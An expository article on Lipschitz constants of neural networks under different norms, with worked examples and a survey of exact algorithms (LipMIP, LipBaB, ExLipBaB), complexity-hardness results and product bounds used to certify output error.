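# Lipschitz constants of neural networks under different norms, and the bounds they give on output error

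## What the Lipschitz constant measures and why the norm matters

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If a function has Lipschitz constant 3, then moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most three times that distance, from any starting point and in any direction. For a neural network, the constant measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. This matters because an image classifier can change its answer after an alteration that no person would notice, and a controller's sensor readings always carry some noise. Multiplying a limit on the size of the alteration or noise by the network's Lipschitz constant gives a limit on the change in the output.

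There are several reasonable ways to measure the distance between two inputs, and the same network generally has a different Lipschitz constant under each. For networks that take large images, the constants under two common measures can differ by a factor of several hundred.

### Networks, norms and the definition

A feed-forward network passes a vector through a series of layers, without loops. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies a fixed nonlinear activation function to each entry of the result. The last layer usually omits the activation. A very common activation is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of a layer is called a unit, and a ReLU unit is called on when its input is positive and off when its input is negative.

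Here is a network small enough to check by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The network takes two numbers and returns one. Its first weight matrix has rows (1, 2) and (1, −1), its second has the single row (1, 1), and its biases are all zero. At the input (1, 0), both hidden units are active and the output is 2.

A norm assigns a length to a vector, and the distance between two vectors is the norm of their difference. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute entry. The vector (3, −4) has L1 norm 7, L2 norm 5 and L∞ norm 4.

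Once we have picked a norm for the inputs and a norm for the outputs, the Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. Usage in the literature is looser than this. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, call any L that works a Lipschitz constant, and add that the smallest one is generally the one of interest. Keeping the name for the smallest avoids some confusion, because most practical methods produce a larger number, which is an upper bound.

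The input and output norms need not match. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) uses K with the subscript p→q for the constant when the input is measured in one norm and the output in another. An "L1 constant", "L2 constant" or "L∞ constant" uses the same norm for both.

### A single layer

For one layer without its activation, the constant has an exact formula. Gouk and colleagues derive it by putting Wx + b into the definition. The bias cancels in the difference of two outputs, which leaves ‖Wa‖ ≤ L‖a‖ with a = x − y. The smallest L that works for every a is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. This factor is the induced matrix norm of W (many authors say operator norm), and it depends on the vector norm:

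- for L1, it is the largest column sum of absolute values;
- for L2, it is the largest singular value, also called the spectral norm;
- for L∞, it is the largest row sum of absolute values.

Under L1, a change of size 1 in input entry j alone changes the output by column j of the matrix W, whose L1 length is that column's absolute sum. Splitting the change over several entries only averages the columns, and an average can't be longer than the longest column, so the constant is the largest absolute column sum. Under L∞, every input entry can change by 1 at the same time. Output entry i changes most when each input change has the same sign as the weight that multiplies it, which gives a total equal to the absolute sum of row i, so the constant is the largest absolute row sum. Under L2, the constant is the spectral norm, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW and has no similar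 formula as a row or column sum.

In the small network, the first weight matrix has absolute column sums 2 and 3 and absolute row sums 3 and 2, so its induced L1 and L∞ norms are both 3. Its spectral norm is about 2.30. Computing the sums takes time proportional to the number of weights. For the spectral norm, Gouk and colleagues use the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and Wᵀ and approaches the true value from below.

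### The slopes of activation functions

For a function of one variable, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope. An activation acts on each entry separately, so if its steepest slope is s, each output entry changes by at most s times the change in its input entry. The activation step therefore has Lipschitz constant s under the L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

Luo and colleagues use calculus to find the steepest slopes of the sigmoid and GELU. The sigmoid σ has slope σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which peaks at 1/4 when σ(z) = 1/2. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its slope peaks at about 1.129 when z = √2. By symmetry, its lowest slope is about −0.129, at z = −√2.

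| Activation | Formula | Slopes lie between |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 and 1 |
| tanh | hyperbolic tangent of z | 0 and 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 0 and 1/4 |
| Softplus | log(1 + eᶻ) | 0 and 1 |
| Swish | z · sigmoid(z) | about −0.10 and 1.10 |
| GELU | z · (normal probability below z) | about −0.13 and 1.13 |

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) groups ReLU, sigmoid and tanh together as "1-Lipschitz", which means that 1 is a valid upper bound on each function's Lipschitz constant. For the sigmoid, 1 is four times the true constant, and Luo and colleagues correct earlier work that had reported it as the constant itself. In a bound that multiplies the constants of ten sigmoid layers, using 1 for each loosens the result by a factor of about a million. Using 1 for GELU is worse, because the result may lie below the true constant and so guarantees nothing.

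Some methods for bounding the constant rely on a slope restriction, meaning that for any two inputs to the activation, the change in output divided by the change in input lies between two fixed numbers, usually 0 and 1. ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus satisfy the restriction for 0 and 1, but GELU and Swish have slopes below 0 at some inputs and above 1 at others.

### The whole network and its Jacobian

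The Jacobian of f at x is the matrix of partial derivatives, with one row for each output and one column for each input. Close to x the network behaves like multiplication by this matrix, so the Jacobian's induced norm is the stretching factor at x. The Lipschitz constant turns out to be the largest such factor over all inputs. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, prove this for Lp norms on both sides, over any convex region with an interior. (A region is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points.)

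The Lipschitz constant can't be smaller than the Jacobian's norm at any point where the derivative exists, because a small enough step in the direction the Jacobian stretches most gives a ratio of output distance to input distance as close as we like to that norm. The constant also can't be larger than the largest Jacobian norm. Along the straight line between any two inputs x and y, the total change in the output is the sum of small changes, each at most the largest Jacobian norm times the length of the step. The step lengths add up to ‖x − y‖, so the total change is at most the largest Jacobian norm times ‖x − y‖.

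The region has to be convex so that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, state the equality for every open region, but their proof also integrates along the segment, and the equality can fail when the segment leaves the region. For example, g(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) is 0 to the left of −1, rises to 2 between −1 and 1, and stays at 2 to the right of 1. The slope is zero everywhere in the region 1 < |x| < 2. But g rises by 2 between a point just left of −1 and a point just right of 1, which are only slightly more than 2 apart, so the Lipschitz constant over this region is 1. Balls and boxes, the regions people mostly care about, are convex, so the equality holds for them.

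Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, write the Jacobian of a feed-forward network as the product of its weight matrices with a diagonal matrix between each consecutive pair. The diagonal entries are the slopes of the activation functions at input x. In a ReLU network these slopes are 1 for units that are on and 0 for units that are off. The Jacobian therefore depends on x only through which units are on, called the activation pattern. The input space splits into regions with one fixed Jacobian each, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest norm among these Jacobians. With n units there may be up to 2ⁿ patterns, and finding the maximum exactly is intractable in general.

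### One output: the gradient and its dual norm

When a network has a single output, its Jacobian is a single row, the transpose of the gradient. The induced norm of a row g is the largest value of g · v over all v with norm at most 1, which is the dual norm of g. The dual norm is therefore the matrix norm of a one-row matrix, although Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, list the dual norm for one output and the matrix norm for several outputs as separate cases.

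Suppose the input may move by a total of 1 in the L1 norm. The output changes most if the whole move goes to the entry with the largest absolute partial derivative, so the L1 constant comes from that entry alone, and the dual of L1 is L∞. If instead every entry may move by up to 1, which is the L∞ condition, the output changes most when all entries move at once, each in the direction that raises the output. The L∞ constant therefore comes from the sum of the absolute partial derivatives, and the dual of L∞ is L1. Under L2, the best step follows the gradient, and L2 is its own dual. The choice of output norm doesn't matter here, because every norm reduces to the absolute value for a single number.

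The small network f has four activation patterns, and all four occur, for example at (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (1, 0).

| Units on | Gradient | Largest entry | Euclidean length | Sum of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ + 2x₂ only | (1, 2) | 2 | √5 | 3 |
| x₁ − x₂ only | (1, −1) | 1 | √2 | 2 |
| both | (2, 1) | 2 | √5 | 3 |

The last three columns use absolute values. The exact constant is the largest number in each column, which is 2 for L1, √5 ≈ 2.236 for L2 and 3 for L∞. For example, moving from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0.1), an L∞ distance of 0.1, changes the output from 2 to 2.3, which is 3 times that distance.

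### What happens at the kinks

ReLU has no slope at zero, so a ReLU network has no Jacobian at inputs where some unit's input is exactly zero. This doesn't matter in theory. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function is differentiable everywhere except on a set of zero volume, and the result of Dirksen and colleagues needs only the points where the function is differentiable.

Software doesn't skip the other points, though. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives by the chain rule, has to use some slope for ReLU at zero, and the PyTorch and TensorFlow libraries use 0. Jordan and Dimakis show that this can produce a wrong slope. Their function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x for every x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns 2 at the origin. A method that maximized over computed slopes would give a constant of 2 instead of 1. In an example from Dirksen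 and colleagues, the computed slope is too low. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) also equals x, but the same convention gives it slope 0 at the origin.

The remedy is Frank Clarke's generalized Jacobian. At a point x, it is the convex hull of all limits of ordinary Jacobians at differentiable points approaching x. For ReLU at zero, the limits are 0 and 1, so the generalized derivative is the interval from 0 to 1. For 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the only limit is 1, which rules out the false value 2. In the small network f, all four regions meet at the origin, where the generalized gradient is the parallelogram whose corners are the four gradients in the table.

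Filling in the space between the limits can't raise the maximum norm. A norm is convex, so it reaches its maximum over the filled-in set at a corner, and every corner is a limit of genuine Jacobians. Jordan and Dimakis can therefore maximize over generalized Jacobians at all inputs, including kinks, and still get the exact constant. They also give a condition, called general position, under which the chain rule with any slope between 0 and 1 at the kinks always returns a member of the generalized Jacobian. Roughly, the condition is that units do not switch at the same inputs more often than the dimensions allow. Both misleading examples violate it, since each has one input and two units that switch at the same point. The weights that violate it have zero volume in the space of possible weights, so randomly drawn weights almost surely satisfy it, but weights set by hand are worth checking.

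### Converting from one norm to another

For any vector v with d entries, ‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₁, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality adds that ‖v‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖v‖₂. Apply these to the gradients of a network with d inputs and one output, remember that each constant uses the dual norm, and the result is a chain:

L1 constant ≤ L2 constant ≤ L∞ constant ≤ √d × L2 constant

For the small network this reads 2 ≤ 2.236 ≤ 3 ≤ 3.162.

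For random networks, the full factor of √d quite possibly appears in practice. Dirksen and colleagues studied wide ReLU networks with Gaussian random weights and no biases, which is roughly how training starts. With high probability, and up to a fixed factor, the L2 constant grows like √d and the L∞ constant like d, so their ratio is about √d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. The L1 constant is of the same order as the L2 constant, even though the gradient at any one input looks like a vector of random Gaussian numbers, whose largest entry is far smaller than its Euclidean length. This is because the constant depends on the worst input, and some inputs have gradients with much larger entries. These results describe networks before training, which may well change the ratios.

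The chain holds only for a single output. With several outputs, the output norm changes too, and the order can reverse. For example, the map that sends a number x to the pair (x, x) has L1 constant 2, L2 constant √2 and L∞ constant 1.

### Which norm for which disturbance

The bound on output error is the Lipschitz constant times the size of the input change, and both depend on the norm, so a smaller constant alone doesn't make one norm better than another. An L1 limit suits disturbances that change a few entries a lot, such as a handful of faulty sensors. An L2 limit suits disturbances that have limited total energy (the sum of the squared changes) and can point in any direction. An L∞ limit suits disturbances that change every entry a little. Dirksen and colleagues call the L∞ case especially relevant for image classification, because a small change to every pixel can be invisible to the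 eye.

Multiplying the exact constants of the small network by the largest possible size of each disturbance gives these limits on the output change:

| Disturbance | L1 bound | L2 bound | L∞ bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry changes by at most 0.1 | **0.200** | 0.224 | 0.300 |
| Euclidean length at most 0.1 | 0.283 | **0.224** | 0.300 |
| Every entry changes by at most 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.316 | **0.300** |

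All nine numbers are valid bounds, and the bold number in each row is the true worst case. A mismatched norm loosens the bound only mildly with two inputs, but with d inputs it can loosen it by a factor of up to √d between L2 and L∞, and up to d between L1 and L∞.

*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) studies controllers that learn by imitating demonstrations, and argues that controlling the L∞ constant is enough to give guarantees for observation noise in other norms too. This works because a vector's L∞ norm is never larger than its L1 or L2 norm, so a disturbance with L1 or L2 length of at most 0.1 also has L∞ length of at most 0.1. However, the resulting limit can be looser than necessary. In the first two rows of the table, it is 0.3 where 0.2 or 0.224 would be enough.

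### Global and local, bounds and estimates

The constant discussed so far is global, meaning that it covers all inputs. A local constant covers only a stated region, such as a ball around one input, and is never larger than the global one. In the small network, only the unit x₁ − x₂ is on at the input (0, −1), and the nearest kink is at a Euclidean distance of about 0.71. The local L2 constant within a ball of radius 0.7 is therefore √2, compared with √5 globally. Within a radius of 0.4 around (−1, 0), both units stay off and the local constant is zero. A guarantee about one input needs only the local constant near it, so local constants are useful for certifying a classifier's individual predictions.

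The exact constant is usually infeasible to compute, so most methods return either an upper bound, which is proven to be at least as large as the true constant, or an estimate, which has no such guarantee. The most common estimate is the largest Jacobian norm over a sample of inputs. If the Jacobians are computed exactly at differentiable points, this estimate never exceeds the true constant but may fall below it. For example, sampling the small network only at (−1, 0) and (0, −1) gives an estimate of 2 for its L∞ constant, whose true value is 3.

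Khromov and Singh compared sampled Jacobian norms with the upper bound from multiplying the layers' constants. They trained a small ReLU classifier on points in a square, where dense sampling is feasible. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 over the training points and 144.2 over a million points spread across the square. The upper bound was 389.1. For ResNet50, a much deeper image classifier, the sampled value and the upper bound differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. They conclude that the sampled value follows the network's real behaviour far more closely, which seems right as a description of the network. But the sampled value can't support a guarantee, because an input outside the sample may have a larger Jacobian norm, and an adversary can search for one.

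## Computing the constant exactly, and why it is hard

The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is the largest Jacobian norm over the activation patterns that some input produces. For example, in the network ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1), the first unit is on when x > 1 and the second is on when x < −1. Each unit alone gives a slope of 1. Both together would give a slope of 2, but no x switches both on, so the constant is 1.

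The obvious method is to list the regions one by one. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a straight line, so 20 units divide the plane into at most 211 regions, far fewer than the million or so conceivable on/off patterns. The count grows steeply with more inputs and layers. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that lists every region of a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n units each, in time about n^(hd) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network. This is feasible for two or three inputs but not for an image, so the algorithms used in practice try to avoid visiting most regions.

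### LipMIP: the search as a mixed-integer program

Jordan and Dimakis built LipMIP, the first exact algorithm for the L1 and L∞ constants of ReLU networks. In the simple case of a network with one output and inputs from a box, LipMIP computes the constant by solving a mixed-integer program, which maximizes a linear expression under linear inequalities while restricting some variables to 0 or 1. Such programs can take exponential time, but off-the-shelf solvers usually finish far sooner.

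LipMIP first passes the box through the network layer by layer, which gives a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the input z of every hidden unit. In the small network ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, the first unit's input lies between −3 and 3 and the second's between −2 and 2. Each unit then gets a variable a, restricted to 0 and 1, which obeys

l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u · a

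If a = 1, z must lie between 0 and u, so the unit is on. If a = 0, z must lie between l and 0, so the unit is off. The network's equations tie z to the input x, so every feasible pattern is one that some input in the box produces.

The next step encodes the gradient. Backpropagation starts from the last layer's weights. At each hidden layer it multiplies every unit's entry by that unit's a, and then multiplies the whole vector by the transposed weight matrix. The product of a with another variable t isn't linear, but if t lies between l and u, four linear inequalities force a new variable p to equal a · t:

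l · a ≤ p ≤ u · a and t − u(1 − a) ≤ p ≤ t − l(1 − a)

When a = 0, the first pair gives p = 0, and when a = 1, the second pair gives p = t. The same method encodes each unit's output a · z in the forward pass. For the small network, the encoded gradient is (a₁ + a₂, 2a₁ − a₂).

The quantity to maximize is the dual norm of the gradient, which is the sum of its absolute entries for the L∞ constant and the largest absolute entry for the L1 constant. Each absolute value needs one more 0–1 variable to record a sign, and the whole problem is then linear. The Euclidean length can't be written this way, so LipMIP doesn't cover the L2 constant. When z is exactly 0, the inequalities allow both a = 0 and a = 1, but the result is still correct as long as the network is in general position.

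As it runs, the solver gradually lowers an upper bound on the values the remaining combinations could give, so stopping it early still yields a valid upper bound on the constant. Letting every a take any value between 0 and 1 gives an ordinary linear program, which can be solved in a fraction of a second but yields a looser upper bound.

Jordan and Dimakis ran LipMIP on networks that tell handwritten ones from sevens, with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units. Over L∞ balls of size 0.1, it took 69 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 70 seconds, so the time varied a lot between networks of the same shape. They also used it to track a network's exact constant during training on synthetic data, and found that the constant grew. It was higher with a penalty on the squared weights than with no penalty, contrary to what many people would expect, and lowest with training on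 adversarially altered inputs. These training results come from one architecture and one dataset, but a loose bound couldn't have shown them, because changes in its looseness would have mixed with changes in the constant.

### LipBaB: splitting the input space

Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021), in *LipBaB*, used a branch-and-bound search that works for every Lp norm, including L2, and over either a bounded region or all inputs. The algorithm keeps a list of regions with an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant in each, and repeatedly splits the region with the highest bound.

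To get the bound, LipBaB sorts the units into those that are on throughout the region, off throughout, or undecided. An undecided unit's slope could be 0 or 1, so the algorithm uses the interval [0, 1] for it in the Jacobian. Multiplying the matrices with interval arithmetic gives a range for every partial derivative. The algorithm then puts the largest absolute value in each range into a matrix U. No Jacobian in the region has an entry larger in absolute value than the matching entry of U, so none has a larger induced norm than U.

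To split a region, LipBaB picks an undecided unit in the earliest layer that has one. All units in earlier layers are already decided, so the chosen unit's input is a linear function of x, and "on" and "off" become two linear inequalities. LipBaB then uses linear programming to check which other units the new inequality decides. Once a region has no undecided units, its Jacobian is known and its bound is exact.

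The search for the L∞ constant of the small network is short enough to follow:

1. Both units start undecided. The first partial derivative lies between 0 and 2 and the second between −1 and 2, so U = (2, 2) and the bound is 4.
2. Splitting on x₁ + 2x₂ gives a bound of 4 where that unit is on and 2 where it is off.
3. The "on" half has the higher bound, so it is split on x₁ − x₂. This gives the exact gradients (1, 2) and (2, 1), both with absolute sum 3.

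The highest bound on the list is now 3, and it is exact, so the constant is 3. The half with bound 2 never needed splitting. In general, Bhowmick and colleagues show that a region of r linear pieces leads to at most 2r − 1 subproblems, and in practice usually far fewer.

The largest network tested had 10 inputs, three hidden layers of 30 units and 3 outputs. Computing the exact constant over a cube of side 0.1 took 56 to 79 seconds, depending on the norm. The first bound, available after 0.2 seconds, was about seven times the exact value (139.8 compared with 19.5 for L2). Most of the improvement came early, with a bound guaranteed to be at most twice the true value available after 9 to 19 seconds.

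The linear-programming solver works to a tolerance of about one ten-millionth, so in rare cases it may accept a region that is really empty. The reported constant can then be too high rather than exact, but a guarantee based on it still holds.

### Quadratic constraints and other activations

Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, write the problem with quadratic constraints, which lets them handle the L2 constant as well as L1 and L∞. Their program passes two vectors through the network: the actual input x, which determines the pattern, and a test direction y of length at most 1. Each layer multiplies y by its weights and by the same 0–1 variables, and the program maximizes the length of y at the output. The solver has to handle the resulting products of variables directly.

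The 2024 note also examines the kinks, where a unit's input is zero. If the program allows inputs to equal zero, it gives an upper bound on the constant, and if it requires every input to be strictly positive or negative, it gives a lower bound. The two bounds agree for networks in general position, but for ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x), whose units both switch at x = 1, the upper bound is 2 and the true constant is 1. Solvers can't handle strict inequalities, so in practice the program has to keep each input some small distance from zero. If that distance is too large, the program misses narrow regions and its answer falls below the true constant. The note derives the formulations without numerical tests, and a journal version followed in 2026.

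The most recent of these algorithms, *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026), extends LipBaB from ReLU networks to any network built from continuous piecewise linear functions. These include max-pooling and MaxMin, an activation that sorts its inputs in pairs and is popular in networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. ExLipBaB splits on which linear piece applies, rather than on whether a unit is on or off. On the four ReLU networks from the LipBaB experiments, it reproduced the earlier constants to more than ten decimal places.

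The table collects run times for ReLU networks. The layer sizes start with the inputs and end with the outputs.

| Algorithm | Layer sizes | Inputs covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 784, 20, 20, 20, 2 | L∞ ball of size 0.1 | 69 s on average |
| LipMIP | 10, 20, 30, 20, 2 | unit cube | 39 s on average |
| LipBaB | 10, 20, 15, 10, 3 | cube of side 0.1 | about 3 s |
| LipBaB | 10, 30, 30, 30, 3 | cube of side 0.1 | 56 to 79 s |
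| ExLipBaB | 9, 16, 16, 1 | all inputs | 21 s |
| ExLipBaB | 11, 12, 12, 1 | all inputs | 37 s |
| ExLipBaB | 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | all inputs | 10.9 hours |
| ExLipBaB | 11, 24, 24, 1 | all inputs | unfinished after 12 hours |

None of these networks has more than 90 hidden units. The machines and norms differ between rows, so the rows can't be used to rank the algorithms, but the input region clearly affects both the running time and the constant. For a MaxMin network with layer sizes 11, 24, 24 and 1, Splittgerber needed about six minutes to find the global L2 constant of 4.23. Restricting every input to between −0.1 and 0.1 cut the time to 5 seconds and gave a local constant of 3.32.

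### NP-hardness, and why approximation doesn't escape it

Better engineering will probably push these sizes up somewhat. A series of results in complexity theory limits how far it can go in general.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the L2 constant exactly is NP-hard, even for a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. Their proof encodes a known hard problem, minimizing a concave quadratic function over a cube, in the network's two weight matrices. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows at most like a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

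This leaves open whether an efficient algorithm can approximate the constant. Jordan and Dimakis answered that for the L1 and L∞ constants, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve the problem 3-SAT grows exponentially in the number of variables. 3-SAT asks whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that involve three variables each. If the hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of N^(1−c) of the true constant, where N is the size of the network's description and c is any fixed positive number. This rules out even very loose guarantees, where the allowed error factor grows almost as fast as N.

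The problem is even harder with two hidden layers. Froese et al. proved in 2025 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output. If that output is passed through one more ReLU, the new function is zero everywhere when the original output is never positive, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, and otherwise the constant is positive. An algorithm guaranteed to be within a factor of a million would still have to return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would solve the NP-hard problem. Froese et al. point out that this rules out an efficient approximation within any factor, for every Lp norm, unless P = NP.

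### Networks with few inputs

These proofs use networks with many inputs, while a controller may have only four or five. Listing the regions takes polynomial time for any fixed number of inputs d, but d appears in the exponent, as in N^d. A running time like 2^d · N would be much better, because the large factor depends only on d and the dependence on N is mild. Problems that can be solved in this kind of running time are called fixed-parameter tractable. With d = 10 and N = 1,000, 2^d · N is about a million steps, while N^d is 10³⁰.

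Froese and colleagues proved that computing the Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, for every Lp norm. W[1]-hardness is the standard evidence that a problem has no fixed-parameter algorithm. Such an algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would give one for finding a clique, a set of k nodes in a graph that are all connected to each other, with k as the parameter. Researchers have looked for a fixed-parameter algorithm for the clique problem for decades without success.

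The proof turns a graph into a network. Each node of the graph has one of k colours, and the problem is to decide whether the graph has a clique with one node of each colour. The network has one input per colour, whose value identifies a node. Groups of three hidden units form narrow spikes. Some spikes occur where an input equals the number assigned to a node, and others where two inputs add up to the number assigned to an edge. The numbering gives each edge a different sum. There are T = k + k(k − 1)/2 spike functions, one for each colour and one for each pair of colours, and all of them can be positive together only if the inputs identify the nodes of a clique.

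Finally, the construction adds an input y. Changing y shifts every other input by T times as much, so each active spike function contributes a slope of 8T in the direction of y. If there is a clique, all T slopes add up to 8T² in some region. If there is none, then at every point at least one spike function is flat, and the dual norm of the gradient never exceeds 8T² − 8. Deciding whether the Lipschitz constant reaches 8T² therefore decides whether the clique exists, and the network has only k + 1 inputs.

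Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the same construction shows that the exponent of N in the running time must grow in proportion to d, so listing the regions is close to the best general method. With h hidden layers the problem is W[h]-hard, a form of hardness that gets stronger as h increases. With unlimited depth, approximating the constant within any factor is NP-hard even for a network with a single input.

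### Positive output weights: the zonotope picture

The spikes in that proof need negative output weights to bring the function back down after it rises. A network with one hidden layer, no biases and only positive output weights is convex, and its Lipschitz constant has a simple geometric description.

A positive output weight c can move inside the ReLU, since c · ReLU(z) = ReLU(cz). The network is then a sum of terms ReLU(a₁ · x), …, ReLU(aₙ · x), where each vector aᵣ combines a unit's input weights with its output weight. Each term equals the largest value of λ(aᵣ · x) for λ between 0 and 1, because the best choice is λ = 1 when aᵣ · x is positive and λ = 0 otherwise. Adding the terms gives

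f(x) = the largest value of z · x over all z in Z

where Z is the set of all sums λ₁a₁ + … + λₙaₙ with every λ between 0 and 1. A set of this form is called a zonotope. In the plane it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equal.

The Lipschitz constant of f is the largest dual norm of any point in Z, which we call R. The constant is at most R because, if z is the point in Z that maximizes z · x, then f(x) − f(y) ≤ z · (x − y), which is at most the dual norm of z times ‖x − y‖. For the point z whose dual norm is R, there is a vector v of norm 1 with z · v = R. Then f(v) ≥ R and f(0) = 0, so the constant is also at least R. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) gives this argument for L2, and it carries over to the other norms unchanged.

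How hard it is to find that point depends on the norm.

For the **L1 constant**, the dual norm is the largest absolute entry. Entry i of z is largest when the sum includes every aᵣ whose entry i is positive, and most negative when it includes every aᵣ whose entry i is negative. The constant is the largest absolute value of these two sums over all coordinates, and computing it takes one pass through the weights.

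For the L∞ constant, the dual norm of z is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which equals the largest value of s · z over all vectors s with entries ±1. Maximizing over z first gives f(s), so the constant is the largest value of f at the 2^d corners of the cube. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs d, but it is NP-hard when d is not fixed.

Computing the **L2 constant** means finding the longest vector in Z. Length is convex, so the maximum is at a corner of Z, where every λ is 0 or 1. We therefore need to find the subset of the vectors a₁, …, aₙ with the longest sum.

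In the small network, the vectors are (1, 2) and (1, −1), and Z is the parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (1, 2), (1, −1) and (2, 1). The first coordinate has positive weights adding to 2 and no negative ones, and the second has positive weights adding to 2 and negative weights adding to −1. The largest total in absolute value is 2, so the L1 constant is 2. At the sign vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the network returns 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the L∞ constant is 3. The corners farthest from the origin are at distance √5, which is the L2 constant. All three constants match the values from the table of gradients.

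Froese and colleagues extend the two easier cases to convex networks of any depth, in which all weights after the first layer are nonnegative. Computing the L1 constant still takes polynomial time, using 2d linear programs, and computing the L∞ constant takes time 2^d multiplied by a polynomial.

The L2 case stayed open until 2026, when Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved that computing the constant is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even if every output weight is 1 and every hidden unit uses at most nine inputs. Two other groups independently proved the same for every Lp norm with a rational p strictly between 1 and ∞. A network whose output weights are all 1 is convex, so its minimum is easy to find, but its L2 constant is still hard to compute.

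The constant is easier to approximate here than for general networks. One method spreads directions evenly over the unit sphere and, for each direction u, adds up all the vectors aᵣ with aᵣ · u > 0. The longest of these sums is within a factor 1 + ε of the constant if there are enough directions, roughly (1/ε)^d up to a constant in the exponent. That number is manageable for three inputs and a tolerance of one percent. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana also show that, under the usual assumptions, no deterministic method has a running time that is the product of a factor depending only on d and a fixed power of 1/ε, so each extra digit of accuracy takes more computation as the number of inputs grows.

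### Worst cases and trained networks

All these theorems are about the hardest networks of a given size. The proofs use networks whose weights are set by hand to encode a graph or a logical formula, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce anything like them. But no one has proved that the constant is easy to compute for trained networks, and the experimental evidence is mixed. ExLipBaB took six minutes on a trained MaxMin network with layer sizes 11, 24, 24 and 1, but had not finished after 12 hours on a trained ReLU network with the same layer sizes.

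Splittgerber suggests that the complexity of the dataset matters even more than the size of the network. The computation took longer for the ReLU network for wine quality than for a larger one for abalone age (37 seconds against 21). This seems like weak evidence, because the order reverses with MaxMin, where wine took 2.4 seconds and abalone took 358.

Although the exact constant is hard to compute, an easily computed upper bound can be tight on a particular network. For the abalone ReLU network, a semidefinite programming bound gave 11.22, and the exact L2 constant is 11.21. For the MaxMin network on the same data, a related bound gave 8.83, almost twice the exact value of 4.49. On a third network, which predicts bicycle rentals, the semidefinite solver failed to converge properly and returned 5,895 as an upper bound, well below the exact constant of 10,802. Without the exact values, a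 reader could not tell from the three bounds alone whether each was tight, loose or wrong.

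## Multiplying the layers' constants

The exact algorithms have handled networks with up to about 90 hidden units, but image classifiers are thousands of times larger. The simplest upper bound for networks that large is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, called the product bound.

The proof takes one line. If f has Lipschitz constant L_f and g has Lipschitz constant L_g, then using the definition twice gives

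‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L_g · ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L_g · L_f · ‖x − y‖

so the constant of g applied after f is at most L_g · L_f. Each further layer adds one more factor. The norm that measures the output of f must also measure the input of g, so the simplest choice is one norm throughout. ReLU contributes a factor of 1, which leaves the product of the weight matrices' induced norms.

For the small network ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the numbers are:

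| Norm | First matrix | Second matrix | Product bound | Exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| L2 | 2.30 | 1.41 | 3.26 | 2.24 |
| L∞ | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

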